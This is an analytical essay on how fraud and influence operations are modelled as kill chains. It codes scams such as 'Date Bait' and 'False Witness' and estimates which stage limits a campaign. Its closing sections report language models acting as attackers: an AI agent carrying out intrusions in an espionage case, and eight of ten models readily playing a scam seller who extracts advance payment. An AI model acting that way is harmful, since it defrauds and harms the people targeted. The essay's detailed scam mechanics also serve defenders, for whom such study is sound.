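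F3 is smaller than FS-ISAC's list, with 123 entries in its matrix in June 2026 according to MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat data. The first release also had no defences matched to the techniques. Cunningham and colleagues promised to add mitigations and the data sources needed for detection, and Trifiletti's *Banks Unite to Fight Financial Fraud with a Common Language* gave autumn 2026 as the date. Until MITRE adds them, a bank can use F3 to describe a fraud but has to work out for itself where to stop it, which Hutchins and colleagues' original matrix was meant to help defenders do.

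### Who moves the money?

In unauthorised fraud, the criminal moves the money without the account holder's permission, as in the takeover above. *What Is Account Takeover Fraud?*, from the US Federal Reserve's payments site, FedPayments Improvement, points out that the criminal benefits from the trust the bank places in a customer who has already logged in. In an authorised payment scam, the criminal deceives the victim into sending the money. The bank sees the right person, with the right password and probably the usual phone, asking for a payment.

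Some frauds combine a scam with an unauthorised payment, as when a caller persuades a customer to read out a one-time code and then uses it to empty the account. The Federal Reserve's FedPayments Improvement site has one classification model for fraudulent payments and another for scams, and it suggests that banks can apply both to a case like this.

An authorised scam may not need several F3 tactics, because when the victim makes the payment, the criminal needs no foothold in the account and has no settings to change. F3 is still useful for some of these scams. Trifiletti reports that it has a technique for each step of a scam in which criminals faked the phone number of Chase, an American bank, told customers that someone had broken into their accounts, and persuaded them to send money through the payment service Zelle. A New York Times journalist who covers fraud nearly fell for it. In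 this scam, though, the criminal poses as the bank that handles the payment, whereas many scams don't involve the bank until the victim pays.

### Ping, zing and sting

OpenAI uses a simpler division, based on scam networks that it has banned from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes three steps:

1. The ping is the cold contact. The scammer attracts attention with a text message, a social media post or an advertisement.
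2. The zing is the emotion. The scammer makes the target feel love, excitement, fear or urgency, because people in that state are easier to manipulate.
3. The sting is the extraction of money.

The steps can overlap. OpenAI found one text message that offered implausibly high pay for little work, which made it both a ping and a zing. OpenAI also considers the choice of distribution channel important to a scam's success, regardless of how much the scammers use AI.

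An operation OpenAI named "False Witness" shows all three steps. Its operators, very likely in Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. For the ping, they advertised at least six fake law firms that offered to recover the losses. For the zing, they posed as attorneys in private messages, claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised their work, and promised to charge nothing until the victim had the money back. They also ran a website that imitated the FBI's complaint centre and directed visitors to a Telegram account. For the sting, they demanded advance fees anyway, including a "service fee" of 15 per cent, and told victims to send cryptocurrency and a screenshot as proof.

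OpenAI could read what these operators typed into ChatGPT but could not verify how much they stole. Their messages are still good evidence of how they worked and of how little a bank would have noticed. The advertisements, fake attorneys and promises all reached the victim on other companies' services. The bank would have seen the cryptocurrency purchase if the victim paid for it from a bank account.

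### What the bank cannot see

This makes F3's first rule, that the bank must see a technique's effects, difficult to apply to scams. A romance scammer may spend weeks on a messaging app winning the victim's affection. A strict reading of the rule excludes this courtship, while a looser one includes it because the payment is one of its effects.

MITRE seems to have used the looser reading elsewhere, since F3 has techniques for things a bank can't see, such as registering domains, forging documents and phoning customers from faked numbers. By the same logic, it could have techniques for flattery, isolation and staged investment gains. The closest fit among the existing tactics is Defense Evasion, where Bergeron and colleagues mention social engineering. But gaining someone's love is not really a way of hiding from a bank, and putting weeks of manipulation under that tactic would leave most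 of the scam in a single category.

FIST, the Fraud Incident Structured Threat Framework, is a useful comparison because it centres on social engineering. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), who work at Taiwan's National Institute of Cyber Security, modelled it on ATT&CK and DISARM. It divides fraud into four phases, with nine tactics and 93 techniques. In Preparation, the fraudster studies targets and builds fake identities and sites. In Promotion, they spread the bait. In Engagement, they build trust and lead the victim to pay or disclose information. In Concealment, they launder the money and remove evidence.

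Dai and colleagues tested FIST on an investment scam run through a messaging platform. Fake experts drew victims into a group, gave them personal advice and asked for growing sums. The analysis lists 13 techniques and a sign that might help defenders detect each one. Four of the signs are in the movement of money, such as unusually large transfers or accounts belonging to shell companies. The other nine are in advertisements, profiles, domains, apps or the wording of messages. A social media company, domain registrar or app store would see most of these signs before a bank did.

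The split of four to nine comes from one case, which the designers chose and coded themselves, and nobody has tested whether the signs work. The analysis also lists no technique specific to the weeks when the scammers built trust, although FIST has a phase for them and should be strongest there. Dai and colleagues write that the scammers built trust through continued contact and fake performance figures, and used fabricated testimonials when victims hesitated. In the Promotion phase, they coded the appeal to greed and the impersonation of famous investors. In Engagement, they coded only the download of a fake trading app, the transfer requests and the transfers.

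The *Scam Tactics & Techniques Framework* (2025), from the Finnish security company F-Secure, divides this middle part in more detail. One of its seven tactics is Persistence of Scam. In network security, persistence means keeping access to a machine, but here it means keeping hold of a person. The techniques include seduction, shaming, peer pressure, gradual commitment and moving the conversation to another platform. The framework also has a technique called "Improve Bait with AI", so analysts can record the use of AI, which F3's rule about tools makes difficult.

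The four models fit together roughly as follows.

| What the operator does | F3 | FIST | F-Secure | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses targets and prepares material | Reconnaissance, Resource Development | Preparation | Reconnaissance and Target Acquisition, Resource Development | |
| Makes contact | Initial Access, if by phishing | Promotion | Victim Contact and Engagement | Ping |
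| Works on the victim's feelings | Defense Evasion, in part | Promotion, Engagement | Persistence of Scam | Zing |
| Gets into an account and prepares it | Initial Access, Positioning | | Access and Exfiltrate Information | |
| Takes the money | Execution | Engagement | Monetization | Sting |
| Makes the money safe to keep | Monetization | Concealment | | |

F3's narrow view has a practical justification. Cunningham and colleagues argue that defenders cannot detect or measure an action whose impact they cannot observe, and a bank gains little from a long list of techniques it cannot detect. F3 is the most useful of the four for a fraud team dealing with account takeovers, because it describes in detail how an account is prepared, a stage that FIST and OpenAI's three steps barely cover. It is a poor guide to the bottleneck in a romance or investment scam. An analyst who relied on it would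 tend to look for the bottleneck among the payment steps, because those are the ones F3 records, even if the scammer's constraint was the number of victims one person could court at a time.

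## Can one chain describe both?

A romance scammer and a covert propagandist may both begin by opening a fake account with someone else's photo. Ben Nimmo, who had researched influence operations, noticed how much they had in common after joining Meta, where other investigators tracked spies, fraudsters and terrorists. In an interview with The Record, *As major elections loom, Meta unveils its internal Online Operations Kill Chain*, he recalled reacting to colleagues' cases with "Hang on, your bad guys do that too?" Eric Hutchins, who had co-written the 2011 Lockheed Martin paper, joined Meta in 2021. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) then proposed the Online Operations Kill Chain, a single ten-phase model for scams, influence operations, espionage, harassment and terrorist recruitment.

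They gave two reasons for wanting one model. First, investigators in different fields used the same words differently. "Exploitation", for example, could mean running unauthorised code on a victim's machine or amplifying propaganda with bots. Second, some operations spanned more than one field, such as Ghostwriter, which combined hacking with forged news. An analyst with a model for only one kind of threat would miss part of what the operator did. The model is for operations in which people target people. Hutchins told The Record that it fits less well when an intruder breaks into network equipment and hopes nobody ever notices.

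### The ten phases

In this model, an asset is anything the operator controls or gains access to. Nimmo and Hutchins include email addresses, bank accounts, office buildings and the beanbags at one Russian troll farm.

1. Acquiring assets. The operator obtains accounts, phone numbers, websites, malware or premises. The Internet Research Agency started out in 2013 by renting an office in St Petersburg, and many scammers register front businesses.
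2. Disguising assets. The operator makes them look authentic. Iranian hackers posed as recruiters, journalists and an aerobics instructor, with matching profiles on several platforms.
3. Gathering information. The operator researches people or topics. An agent for Chinese intelligence in the United States looked for potential recruits on social media from 2015 to 2020.
4. Coordinating and planning. The operator organises the work of people or programs. In 2018 a Mexican operator showed on video how a spreadsheet could coordinate automated Twitter accounts.
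5. Testing platform defences. The operator tries out material to see what gets caught. Hackers may upload their own malware to VirusTotal, a site that checks files against antivirus programs.
6. Evading detection. The operator keeps sidestepping those defences. Anti-vaccine campaigners in France wrote *vaccin* as "vaxcin" to defeat keyword filters.
7. Indiscriminate engagement. The operator publishes without trying to reach anyone in particular. The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service.
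8. Targeted engagement. The operator puts material in front of chosen people. Iranian hackers posing as recruiters sent their targets fake interview apps, which delivered malware only after the target had interacted with them in real time.
9. Compromising assets. The operator takes over other people's accounts or information, or tries to. Some persuade the administrators of a Facebook page to add them as administrators, then remove everyone else.
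10. Enabling longevity. The operator acts to survive a takedown. After Twitter removed one Spamouflage persona, the operators gave its name and photograph to accounts that already existed and posted, "This is my new account."

Disguise and evasion are easy to confuse. An operator chooses a disguise once and maintains it, but evades detection repeatedly, for example by changing internet addresses every few days.

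Most kill chains, including the one from 2011, begin with reconnaissance. Nimmo and Hutchins put two phases before it because anyone who wants to study targets on a social network usually needs an account there first. Setting one up takes an internet address, an email address or phone number, and probably a false name. Starting the chain this early gives defenders a chance to act before the operator has contacted anybody. In their hypothetical example, an influence operation registers accounts through an obscure email provider, gives them AI-generated faces and uses them to spam links to state media. A platform that learns to spot the combination of provider and faces might remove the next batch before they post.

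They also admit only behaviour that an investigator has observed or can demonstrate with high confidence. If an account's profile links to an encrypted messaging app, the analyst can record that the operator uses the app, but not a theory about the operator's strategic goal. This suits a model for pooling evidence, since one team can check another's observations more easily than its theories about motive. DISARM's Plan phase, by contrast, includes a tactic for the operator's objectives.

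Finally, the phases are modular, because not every operator goes through all of them. PeaceData, a fake news site that the Internet Research Agency ran in 2020, recruited real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. Nimmo and Hutchins found no evidence that its operators posted indiscriminately or compromised anyone's accounts. They still repeat a milder form of the 2011 claim about single breaks, writing that disrupting one tactic "can disrupt an entire operation". In their summary, they write more cautiously that breaking one link can disrupt at least part of an operation, and breaking many can disrupt it comprehensively.

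### A hack and a leak

In 2016 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, hacked Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and leaked the stolen emails through the website DCLeaks. It also invented people to support the leak, including the hacker "Guccifer 2.0" and the journalist "Alice Donovan". A US Justice Department indictment later described the operation in far more detail than investigators can usually publish. Nimmo and Hutchins used the indictment and other public reports to fill all ten phases with 58 entries. The phase for acquiring assets alone has 13, including a rented server in Malaysia and a Pinterest account.

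The 2011 chain fits the first half of the operation well. The GRU sent spearphishing emails (phishing aimed at particular people), used the stolen passwords, installed malware that logged keystrokes, and took the data out through a middleman server. That model ends with the theft, but the GRU then used the stolen material publicly. An influence model such as RICHDATA suits the second half, in which false personas offered the documents to reporters and other people by email and private message, but its stages don't cover the movement of malware through a victim's network.

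An analyst could use both models and still miss what connects the theft and the leak. Nimmo and Hutchins put the spearphishing emails and the offers of hacked documents in the same phase, targeted engagement, because in both cases someone using a false identity wrote to a chosen person. The first two phases of their chain include the email accounts, domains and personas used for both the theft and the leak. A provider that found one suspicious account could therefore look for links to both.

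The coding also shows that the phases can happen out of numerical order. The GRU had to steal the documents (phase nine) before it could send them out (phase eight), and it could search victims' devices for keywords (phase three) only after gaining access to them. Nimmo and Hutchins chose a case with exceptionally good evidence, so most investigators should not expect to fill in as much of the chain.

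### "Date Bait" in two models

DCLeaks was not an attempt to take money from its victims. The "Date Bait" scam is a useful test on fraud because OpenAI could read much of what the scammers wrote to one another and to their victims. The scammers, very likely working from Cambodia, advertised a fake high-end dating service called Klub Romantis to Indonesian men, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man to choose a type of woman and relationship and then sent him to Telegram.

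There, staff using ChatGPT and automated messages led him to dating platforms with names like LoveCode. A "mentor" set him increasingly expensive tasks, such as buying a VIP card or supporting a "chosen girl" in a competition. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee, a step they called the "kill", then blocked him and marked his case closed. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a made-up data error. That is about $1,200, so OpenAI's figure of $12,000 appears to be an error.

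OpenAI did not code the case in either model, so the table rests on judgement and some rows could go elsewhere.

| What the scammers did | Online Operations Kill Chain | F3 tactic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set up OpenAI accounts, Telegram accounts and dating platforms | Acquiring assets | Resource Development |
| Invented Klub Romantis, with a logo, and fictitious clients who won prizes | Disguising assets | Resource Development |
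| Asked each man what he was looking for | Gathering information | Reconnaissance, loosely |
| Divided the work between teams and estimated each victim's "kill" value | Coordinating and planning | None |
| Advertised to men with expensive tastes | Targeted engagement | None, unless the ad counts as phishing |
| Moved them from the chatbot to Telegram | Evading detection | Defense Evasion |
| Flirted with them and pressed them to complete tasks | Targeted engagement | Defense Evasion, in part |
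| Got them to pay by bank transfer or digital wallet | Targeted engagement | Execution |
| Turned the payments into money they could keep | None | Monetization, though OpenAI does not describe how |

The move to Telegram counts as evasion because Nimmo and Hutchins treated PeaceData's switch from social media messages to email that way. It is less clear whether the payments count as execution. Bergeron and colleagues define execution as running malicious code or initiating fraudulent transactions, but here the victims initiated the payments. Cunningham and colleagues define it more broadly, as behaviour that directly advances the fraud, which easily covers the payments but also covers the flirting.

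The ten phases show how the scam worked as a business. Its departments included "Lead Generation" and a "Reception Team", and the scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A bank would see none of this, and F3 has no tactic for it. F3 does have a place for the cash-out, which the ten phases lack. Nimmo and Hutchins come closest with the front companies that scammers use to collect and launder money, which they list under acquiring assets.

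The ten phases also don't separate the stages that OpenAI calls ping, zing and sting. The advertisement, the seduction and the demand for money all fall under targeted engagement, so the phase names alone would not show at which point men gave up or paid. An analyst can separate these stages by recording techniques and procedures. The AI receptionist can be recorded the same way, since Nimmo and Hutchins name software in their own examples. F3 excludes it under its rule that a tool is not a technique.

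Neither coding records how many men each worker was handling at once, but the scammers had ChatGPT write status reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and the "kill" value. Their messages suggested that they might have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

### "Silver Lining Playbook": an operation without a known purpose

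OpenAI also banned a small group of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. Their users wanted information about people and offices in the United States, help with face-swapping software, and emails offering consulting work. The case doesn't fit an influence or fraud model well, because the emails don't seem meant to persuade the public or take money. OpenAI thought the emails resembled a foreign intelligence service's approach to a potential recruit.

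| Phase | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Acquiring assets | ChatGPT accounts; a company website; a request for help installing FaceFusion, a face-swapping program |
| Disguising assets | Emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, Nimbus Hub Consulting, whose team page matched some LinkedIn profiles |
| Gathering information | Questions about the locations of federal offices and staff, Voice of America presenters, and forums for finance professionals; screenshots of one person's LinkedIn profile |
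| Evading detection | Use of VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT |
| Targeted engagement | Drafts of emails to state officials and policy analysts, with no proof that anyone sent them |
| The other five phases | None reported |

The ten phases work here because an analyst can fill them in without knowing what the operator wanted. The coding also lets another company search for the same false consultancy or style of email. But it covers only observable behaviour. Each draft tried to move the recipient to a video call on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams, and one user had asked specifically about swapping faces live. This suggests that someone meant to appear on the call with a different face. Nobody observed such a call, so the analyst has to leave the idea out and list FaceFusion as one more item in the first row. The idea is most likely to help the official deciding whether to trust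 the face on the screen, so a sensible analyst would record it beside the coding and label it a hypothesis.

The coding could also make an innocent recruiter look sinister. Recruiters research people, write flattering emails and suggest video calls, and some use VPNs. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the requests looked like ordinary recruitment or software installation. It was suspicious because the users seemed to be disguising their location. The consultancy's staff were supposedly in Hong Kong, but the users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters typical of the mainland and were mostly active during mainland business hours.

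### Loops, effects and blind spots

Critics have long objected that attackers don't move in a straight line. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber kill chain is outdated says Carbon Black*, Tom Kellermann of the security company Carbon Black argued that the 2011 model was "no longer relevant" because attacks had become iterative. Hutchins answers in The Record that the chain guides the investigator, who can start at step three or step seven and work in both directions until the operator's timeline is complete.

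Nimmo and Hutchins describe a "daisy-chain effect" among operators who keep coming back, in which the late phases of one operation lead into the early phases of the next. They treat an operation as new if the operator has changed most of its procedures for acquiring and disguising assets. By this rule, a harassment network that returns with the same internet addresses and branding is continuing the same operation, while people linked to the Internet Research Agency started a new one in Ghana in 2020, with new premises and a fake local charity.

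These answers handle loops better than parallel work. In the "Date Bait" scam, some men were reading ads while others were paying the last fee. Stopping the ads would have cut the supply of new victims but would not have helped the men already dealing with a "mentor". To predict the effect of disrupting one activity, an analyst needs to know which activities depend on which others, and the list of phases does not include that information. MITRE has a separate tool for this, Attack Flow, which links the evidence from an incident into sequences.

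Like DISARM, the model records what operators do, not what results. Nimmo and Hutchins define engagement as any attempt to interact with outsiders, successful or not, so a Spamouflage post with a popular hashtag counts as targeted engagement even if only Spamouflage's own accounts respond. "Date Bait", which OpenAI thinks was defrauding hundreds of people a month, and "Silver Lining Playbook", whose emails may never have been sent, both have entries in the targeted engagement phase. Nimmo and Hutchins reply that the model is for tactical analysis and was never meant to measure anything as large as the health of a society. That is fair, but a team choosing which operation to tackle first still needs a separate measure of harm.

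Nimmo and Hutchins acknowledge that no single defender sees every phase. Social media companies usually have a better view of the accounts and connections on their own platforms, while outside researchers can follow an operator's public behaviour across many platforms. They recommend sharing evidence, though privacy rules may limit what a company can pass on. For example, a lead from Meta, which could see who ran the Facebook pages involved, helped OpenAI find an operation it called "No Bell". OpenAI could see that a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing posts for those pages, which posed as African news outlets. The same user wrote long articles that appeared on real African news sites, many under the name of a Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists.

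Sharing evidence does not remove a bias in the model itself. Nimmo and Hutchins built their model from the abuses that Meta's own teams handle. It is most detailed about accounts and disguises, which a platform sees, and has no phase for cash-out, which a platform rarely sees. F3 has the opposite gap. Muller (2024) argues in *Cybersecurity in practice* that the 2011 chain shapes how people construct and respond to security threats. Any of these models could have the same effect on a team that treats it as complete.

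### What has a shared chain helped investigators do?

Nimmo's best example is AI-generated profile pictures. In December 2019 Nimmo and colleagues at the research company Graphika reported the first large-scale use of them in an influence operation. Unlike a stolen photograph, such a picture has no original for a suspicious user to find with an image search. Similar faces later appeared in scams and espionage, and all four networks in Meta's April 2022 report on influence operations used them. Investigators who compare cases across fields can develop one way of detecting the faces and use it against all these operators. Teams with separate models could easily have treated each case as a separate problem. Still, Nimmo's team spotted the faces before the ten phases existed, so the example is better evidence for comparing cases across fields than for using this particular chain.

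Nimmo also uses the phases as a checklist, asking of each operation whether the team knows how it acquires and disguises its accounts. The shared vocabulary prevents misunderstandings too. Nimmo noted that one investigator takes "persistence" to mean continuing to post, while another takes it to mean leaving malware on a computer. All of this evidence comes from the people who designed the model, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of how quickly teams catch operations with and without it. In *Meta maps way to 'kill' online deception campaigns*, Hutchins called the framework "not a magic bullet" and gave more weight to collaboration.

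Coded cases are also hard to compare. In its guide to translating the Meta model into its own codes, DISARM objects that a single Meta entry can combine several claims. "Posing as fictional journalist" means both that the persona is invented and that it claims to be a journalist. An analyst who can confirm only one of these has no accurate code to use. DISARM tries to limit each of its newer techniques to a single claim.

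Meta no longer uses one chain for everything. Its *Threat Research Indicators*, a public collection of evidence about the operations it has found, is organised by the ten phases. For scams, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) introduced a separate Fraud Attack Chain with five stages: build infrastructure, prepare digital assets, engage, execute and clean up. The *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) uses it again, in a different chapter from influence operations. The first three stages largely restate the ten phases. The last two cover getting the victim to hand over money or information and then moving the money, which the ten phases leave out. Meta also matches stages to the defenders best placed to act, with governments and police at the start, platforms when accounts are being prepared, and banks at the payment.

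Meta's change of approach suggests that one chain can describe both kinds of campaign until the operator has someone's attention. After that, a fraudster needs a payment and an influence operator needs to be believed, and different people hold the evidence for each. Splitting the models also brings back some of the difficulty of comparing cases between companies. In its 2025 report, Meta described removing a Cambodian network that impersonated law enforcement to defraud people who had already lost money to scams. Two months later, OpenAI reported "False Witness", a similar operation that also very likely came from Cambodia. Meta divides such a scam into five stages and OpenAI into three, so anyone checking whether they found the same criminals has to match the cases by hand.

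## How can defenders tell which stage limits a campaign?

The models so far name a campaign's stages, but defenders need numbers to tell which stage limits the campaign. Suppose each case, meaning one attempt on a target, goes through n stages in order. Stage i passes a share pᵢ of the cases that reach it, costs the operator cᵢ per case, and can handle at most Kᵢ cases a day.

Of the cases that enter stage i, a share pᵢ × pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₙ ends in success. If that share is 4 per cent, the operator has to put 25 cases through the stage to get one success. Adding up what each stage costs on this basis gives

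cost per success = c₁ / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) + c₂ / (p₂ × … × pₙ) + … + cₙ / pₙ

The same product turns a stage's capacity into the number of successes it allows. A campaign cannot achieve more than its tightest stage allows, so

successes per day = the smallest value, over all stages i, of Kᵢ × pᵢ × pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₙ

The stage with the smallest value is the bottleneck.

### An invented fraud

Imagine a fraud with three stages. The operator sends messages, staff talk to the people who reply, and accomplices cash out the payments.

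| Stage | Cases it can handle per day | Share it passes | Successes it allows per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact | 100,000 | 1% | 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 40 |
| Conversation | 200 | 5% | 200 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 8 |
| Cash-out | 20 | 80% | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |

Conversation is the bottleneck in this campaign. A thousand people reply each day, but staff can answer only 200 of them. Ten of those agree to pay, which uses half the cash-out team's capacity, and the fraud succeeds eight times. Better messages would not help, because they would only add to the 800 unanswered replies.

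Now the operator uses AI to handle ten times as many conversations. The conversation stage could support 80 successes a day, but successes only double, to 16, because 50 people a day agree to pay and cash-out can process only 20 of them.

The change also affects how useful a defence is. Suppose banks halved cash-out capacity from 20 cases a day to ten. Before AI, output would have stayed at eight, and a bank measuring the effect might have dropped the policy as useless. After AI, the same policy would cut output from 16 to eight.

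Costs determine whether the fraud is worth running at all, which is separate from which stage limits it. Suppose a message costs a tenth of a cent, a conversation $5 and a cash-out $50. One success then costs $2.50 in messages, $125 in conversations and $62.50 in cash-outs, or $190 in total. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to five cents, the total drops to about $66, and a fraud that takes $150 from each victim becomes profitable. Cheaper conversations could therefore bring in new operators, even where they do little for an established operator who is short of cash-out capacity.

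### Costs by phase in computer intrusions

Google DeepMind has published estimates of what each stage of a computer intrusion costs. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could make expensive stages cheap. They proposed tracking this change the way statisticians track inflation, by keeping a basket of typical attacks and estimating how much AI lowers the cost of each part.

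The researchers studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches, and chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a site with traffic), interception of other people's connections, zero-day attacks, and two ways of abusing websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. They used the seven phases of the Lockheed Martin kill chain as the stages.

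Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen famous intrusions, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds compromise. For each phase, they estimated the working days and direct expenses that a specialist of median skill at Google would need without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues priced the labour at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that made up at least 10 per cent of the total cost.

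| Phase | Intrusions in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

These shares limit what AI can save, since making weaponization free would still leave, on average, 64 per cent of the cost. The averages are also sensitive to individual cases. Leaving out SolarWinds reduces the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500.

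The 10 per cent rule identifies expensive phases, which do not always limit output. In the invented fraud, cash-out accounted for a third of the cost before AI, so it would have qualified as a bottleneck, but making it easier would not have increased the number of successes. The estimates also assume a specialist who can do everything. Someone who cannot write an exploit cannot complete the weaponization phase at any price, so a model that writes one for them adds a new attacker.

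In the framework's last step, evaluators test an AI model on tasks from the bottleneck phases, compare its speed and success rate with a human's, and combine the results into a "cost differential score". The published results are mostly success rates on puzzles. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 puzzles, with a limit of 30 commands per puzzle. Its success rate was highest for evading detection (40 per cent) and lowest for exploiting vulnerabilities (6 per cent). Rodriguez and colleagues judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

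That judgement is out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, and the AI agent in the espionage case Anthropic reported has since worked through intrusions from reconnaissance to data theft. For fraud, *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) put the cost of the whole conversation stage at a few cents or less for most current models.

### Stolen passwords and scarce mules

Outsiders can rarely see an operator's capacity directly, but shortages and gluts affect prices. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) noted that stolen bank logins sold for only about 5 per cent of the money in the accounts. If emptying an account were easy, thieves would not sell the login for so little. They concluded that thieves had far more passwords than they could use and too few money mules.

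Thieves need mules because a bank can trace and reverse a transfer made with a stolen password. In the United States, a rule called Regulation E limits a consumer's loss to $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it, so the bank has a strong reason to recover the money. The thief might therefore send $100 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $10 and irreversibly wires $90 abroad. When the bank reverses the first payment, the victim has lost nothing, the mule has lost $90, and the thief has $90. Florêncio and Herley concluded that the thief had really robbed the mule, or the mule's bank if the mule could not repay.

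Each money mule can move only a limited amount. The mule stops being useful once the first victim notices a missing payment, so the thief wants to send money quickly. But a large sum may tempt the mule to keep it, and money that passes straight through an account attracts the bank's attention.

Phishers' choice of targets fits this explanation. In 2007 the four largest US investment firms drew less than 1 per cent of phishing attacks, while PayPal drew 40 per cent. Fidelity, one of the four, managed about a hundred times as much money as PayPal handled in a year and asked customers for only a username and password. But getting money out of Fidelity was harder, because its customers use their accounts for saving, whereas PayPal's main business is letting strangers pay each other.

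The invented example matches Florêncio and Herley's conclusion that a small cut in the number of stolen accounts "will not reduce fraud at all" until stolen accounts become the scarce item. They therefore advised banks to prioritize spending on detecting bad transfers over spending on stronger logins.

The same two researchers had suggested a year earlier that prices may also be low because sellers in criminal chatrooms often cheat, so buyers pay little even for good data. Both explanations may be right, and defenders cannot distinguish them by price alone. The journalist Brian Krebs objected, as jabenninghoff (2012) recounts in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which are liable for such losses. This undermines the claim that only mules and their banks lose money. The argument about capacity still holds, since thieves who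 empty business accounts also use mules, as in the takeovers FS-ISAC described.

### Spam and its banks

Even a stage with spare capacity can be a good place to attack if the operator would struggle to replace what defenders remove. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for such a stage in the sale of medicines, fake watches and pirated software through spam. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, worked out which sales programmes ran the sites, and placed more than 100 orders to see who handled the money. One Viagra advertisement led to a site with a domain from a Russian registrar, a web server in Brazil and a payment page hosted in Turkey. The payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills came from India.

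Several stages were concentrated in a few hands, so Levchenko and colleagues also compared how easily a spammer could find a substitute.

| What the seller needs | Largest suppliers | Alternatives | Cost of switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain names | One registrar had almost 40% of the domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 a name in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider had just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of providers and millions of hacked computers | $5 to $200 per thousand hacked computers |
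| A bank to accept card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | Few banks knowingly take such business | Set-up fees and a wait of at least five days, often weeks |

They kept ordering for four months afterwards. Many programmes changed banks, but almost always to another bank on the original list. Only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues measured the damage from an intervention as the cost of the replacement plus the sales lost while waiting for it. The invented fraud succeeds eight times a day, so it would lose less than one success if it replaced a domain in an hour, but 40 if it took five days to replace its only payment account.

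Levchenko and colleagues called payment a bottleneck in the sense that it had the fewest substitutes. Their data do not show that the banks were limiting sales in 2010, and the bank in Azerbaijan could presumably have processed more orders. The result also comes from merchants who needed Visa or Mastercard to sell goods to ordinary shoppers. A scammer who can ask for cryptocurrency or a bank transfer has other ways to be paid.

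### Why an implausible email can pay

An operator can also choose whom to let through a stage, which changes the pass rates of later stages. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this to explain why scammers send emails about stolen West African millions that most people find laughable. On one website that collects scam emails, 51 per cent of the emails named Nigeria and 34 per cent named another West African country, although the scammers could have claimed to be from anywhere.

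Suppose that a share d of the population would end up paying. Each payer brings the scammer a net gain of G, and each conversation with anyone else wastes C. Talking to everyone is profitable only if d × G is greater than (1 − d) × C, which is the same as

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in a hundred would pay, a scammer who talks to everyone profits only if each payer brings in more than 99 times what a wasted conversation costs. Otherwise the scammer has to be selective, and selection errors become more expensive as victims become rarer.

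In one of Herley's examples, G is nine times C. Given one person who would pay and one who would not, the scammer's method of scoring targets scores the one who would pay higher 90 per cent of the time. If one person in ten would pay, the most profitable strategy reaches 82 per cent of those people. If one in a hundred would, it reaches only 34 per cent. A tenfold drop in the number of potential victims therefore reduces the number of people who lose money 24-fold.

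Herley argued that an absurd story in a scam email puts off sceptics before they reply. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and that effort is wasted on a sceptic who answers a believable email, chats for a week and then backs out.

This works in the invented fraud too. With the ordinary message, 1,000 people reply, including 50 who would pay, but the staff reach only ten of those 50. A ridiculous message brings 200 replies, and 10 per cent of those people would pay. The staff can now answer everyone, so 20 people agree to pay and 16 payments get through. This doubles the scammer's takings, even though 30 fewer willing victims reply.

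Herley's argument shows that an absurd email can be profitable, but not that scammers write absurd emails for that reason. The commentary *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners with little money might be copying a familiar format and mostly failing, while a few emails that are more believable earn more.

### Does cheap conversation undo the argument?

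Herley's argument depends on each conversation having a cost, C. If C is zero, a scammer loses nothing by talking to everybody. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that language models push scams in this direction because one scammer can now run "hundreds or thousands of cons in parallel".

Squire, who works at F-Secure, measured what such a conversation costs. Squire asked ten current models to play a seller on Facebook Marketplace who gives away patio furniture but wants $70 in advance for delivery, or $35 now and $35 later if the buyer hesitates. The same model played the buyer. The seller's instructions didn't use the word "scam" or include any trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, and the buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations.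 Running both sides cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents a conversation.

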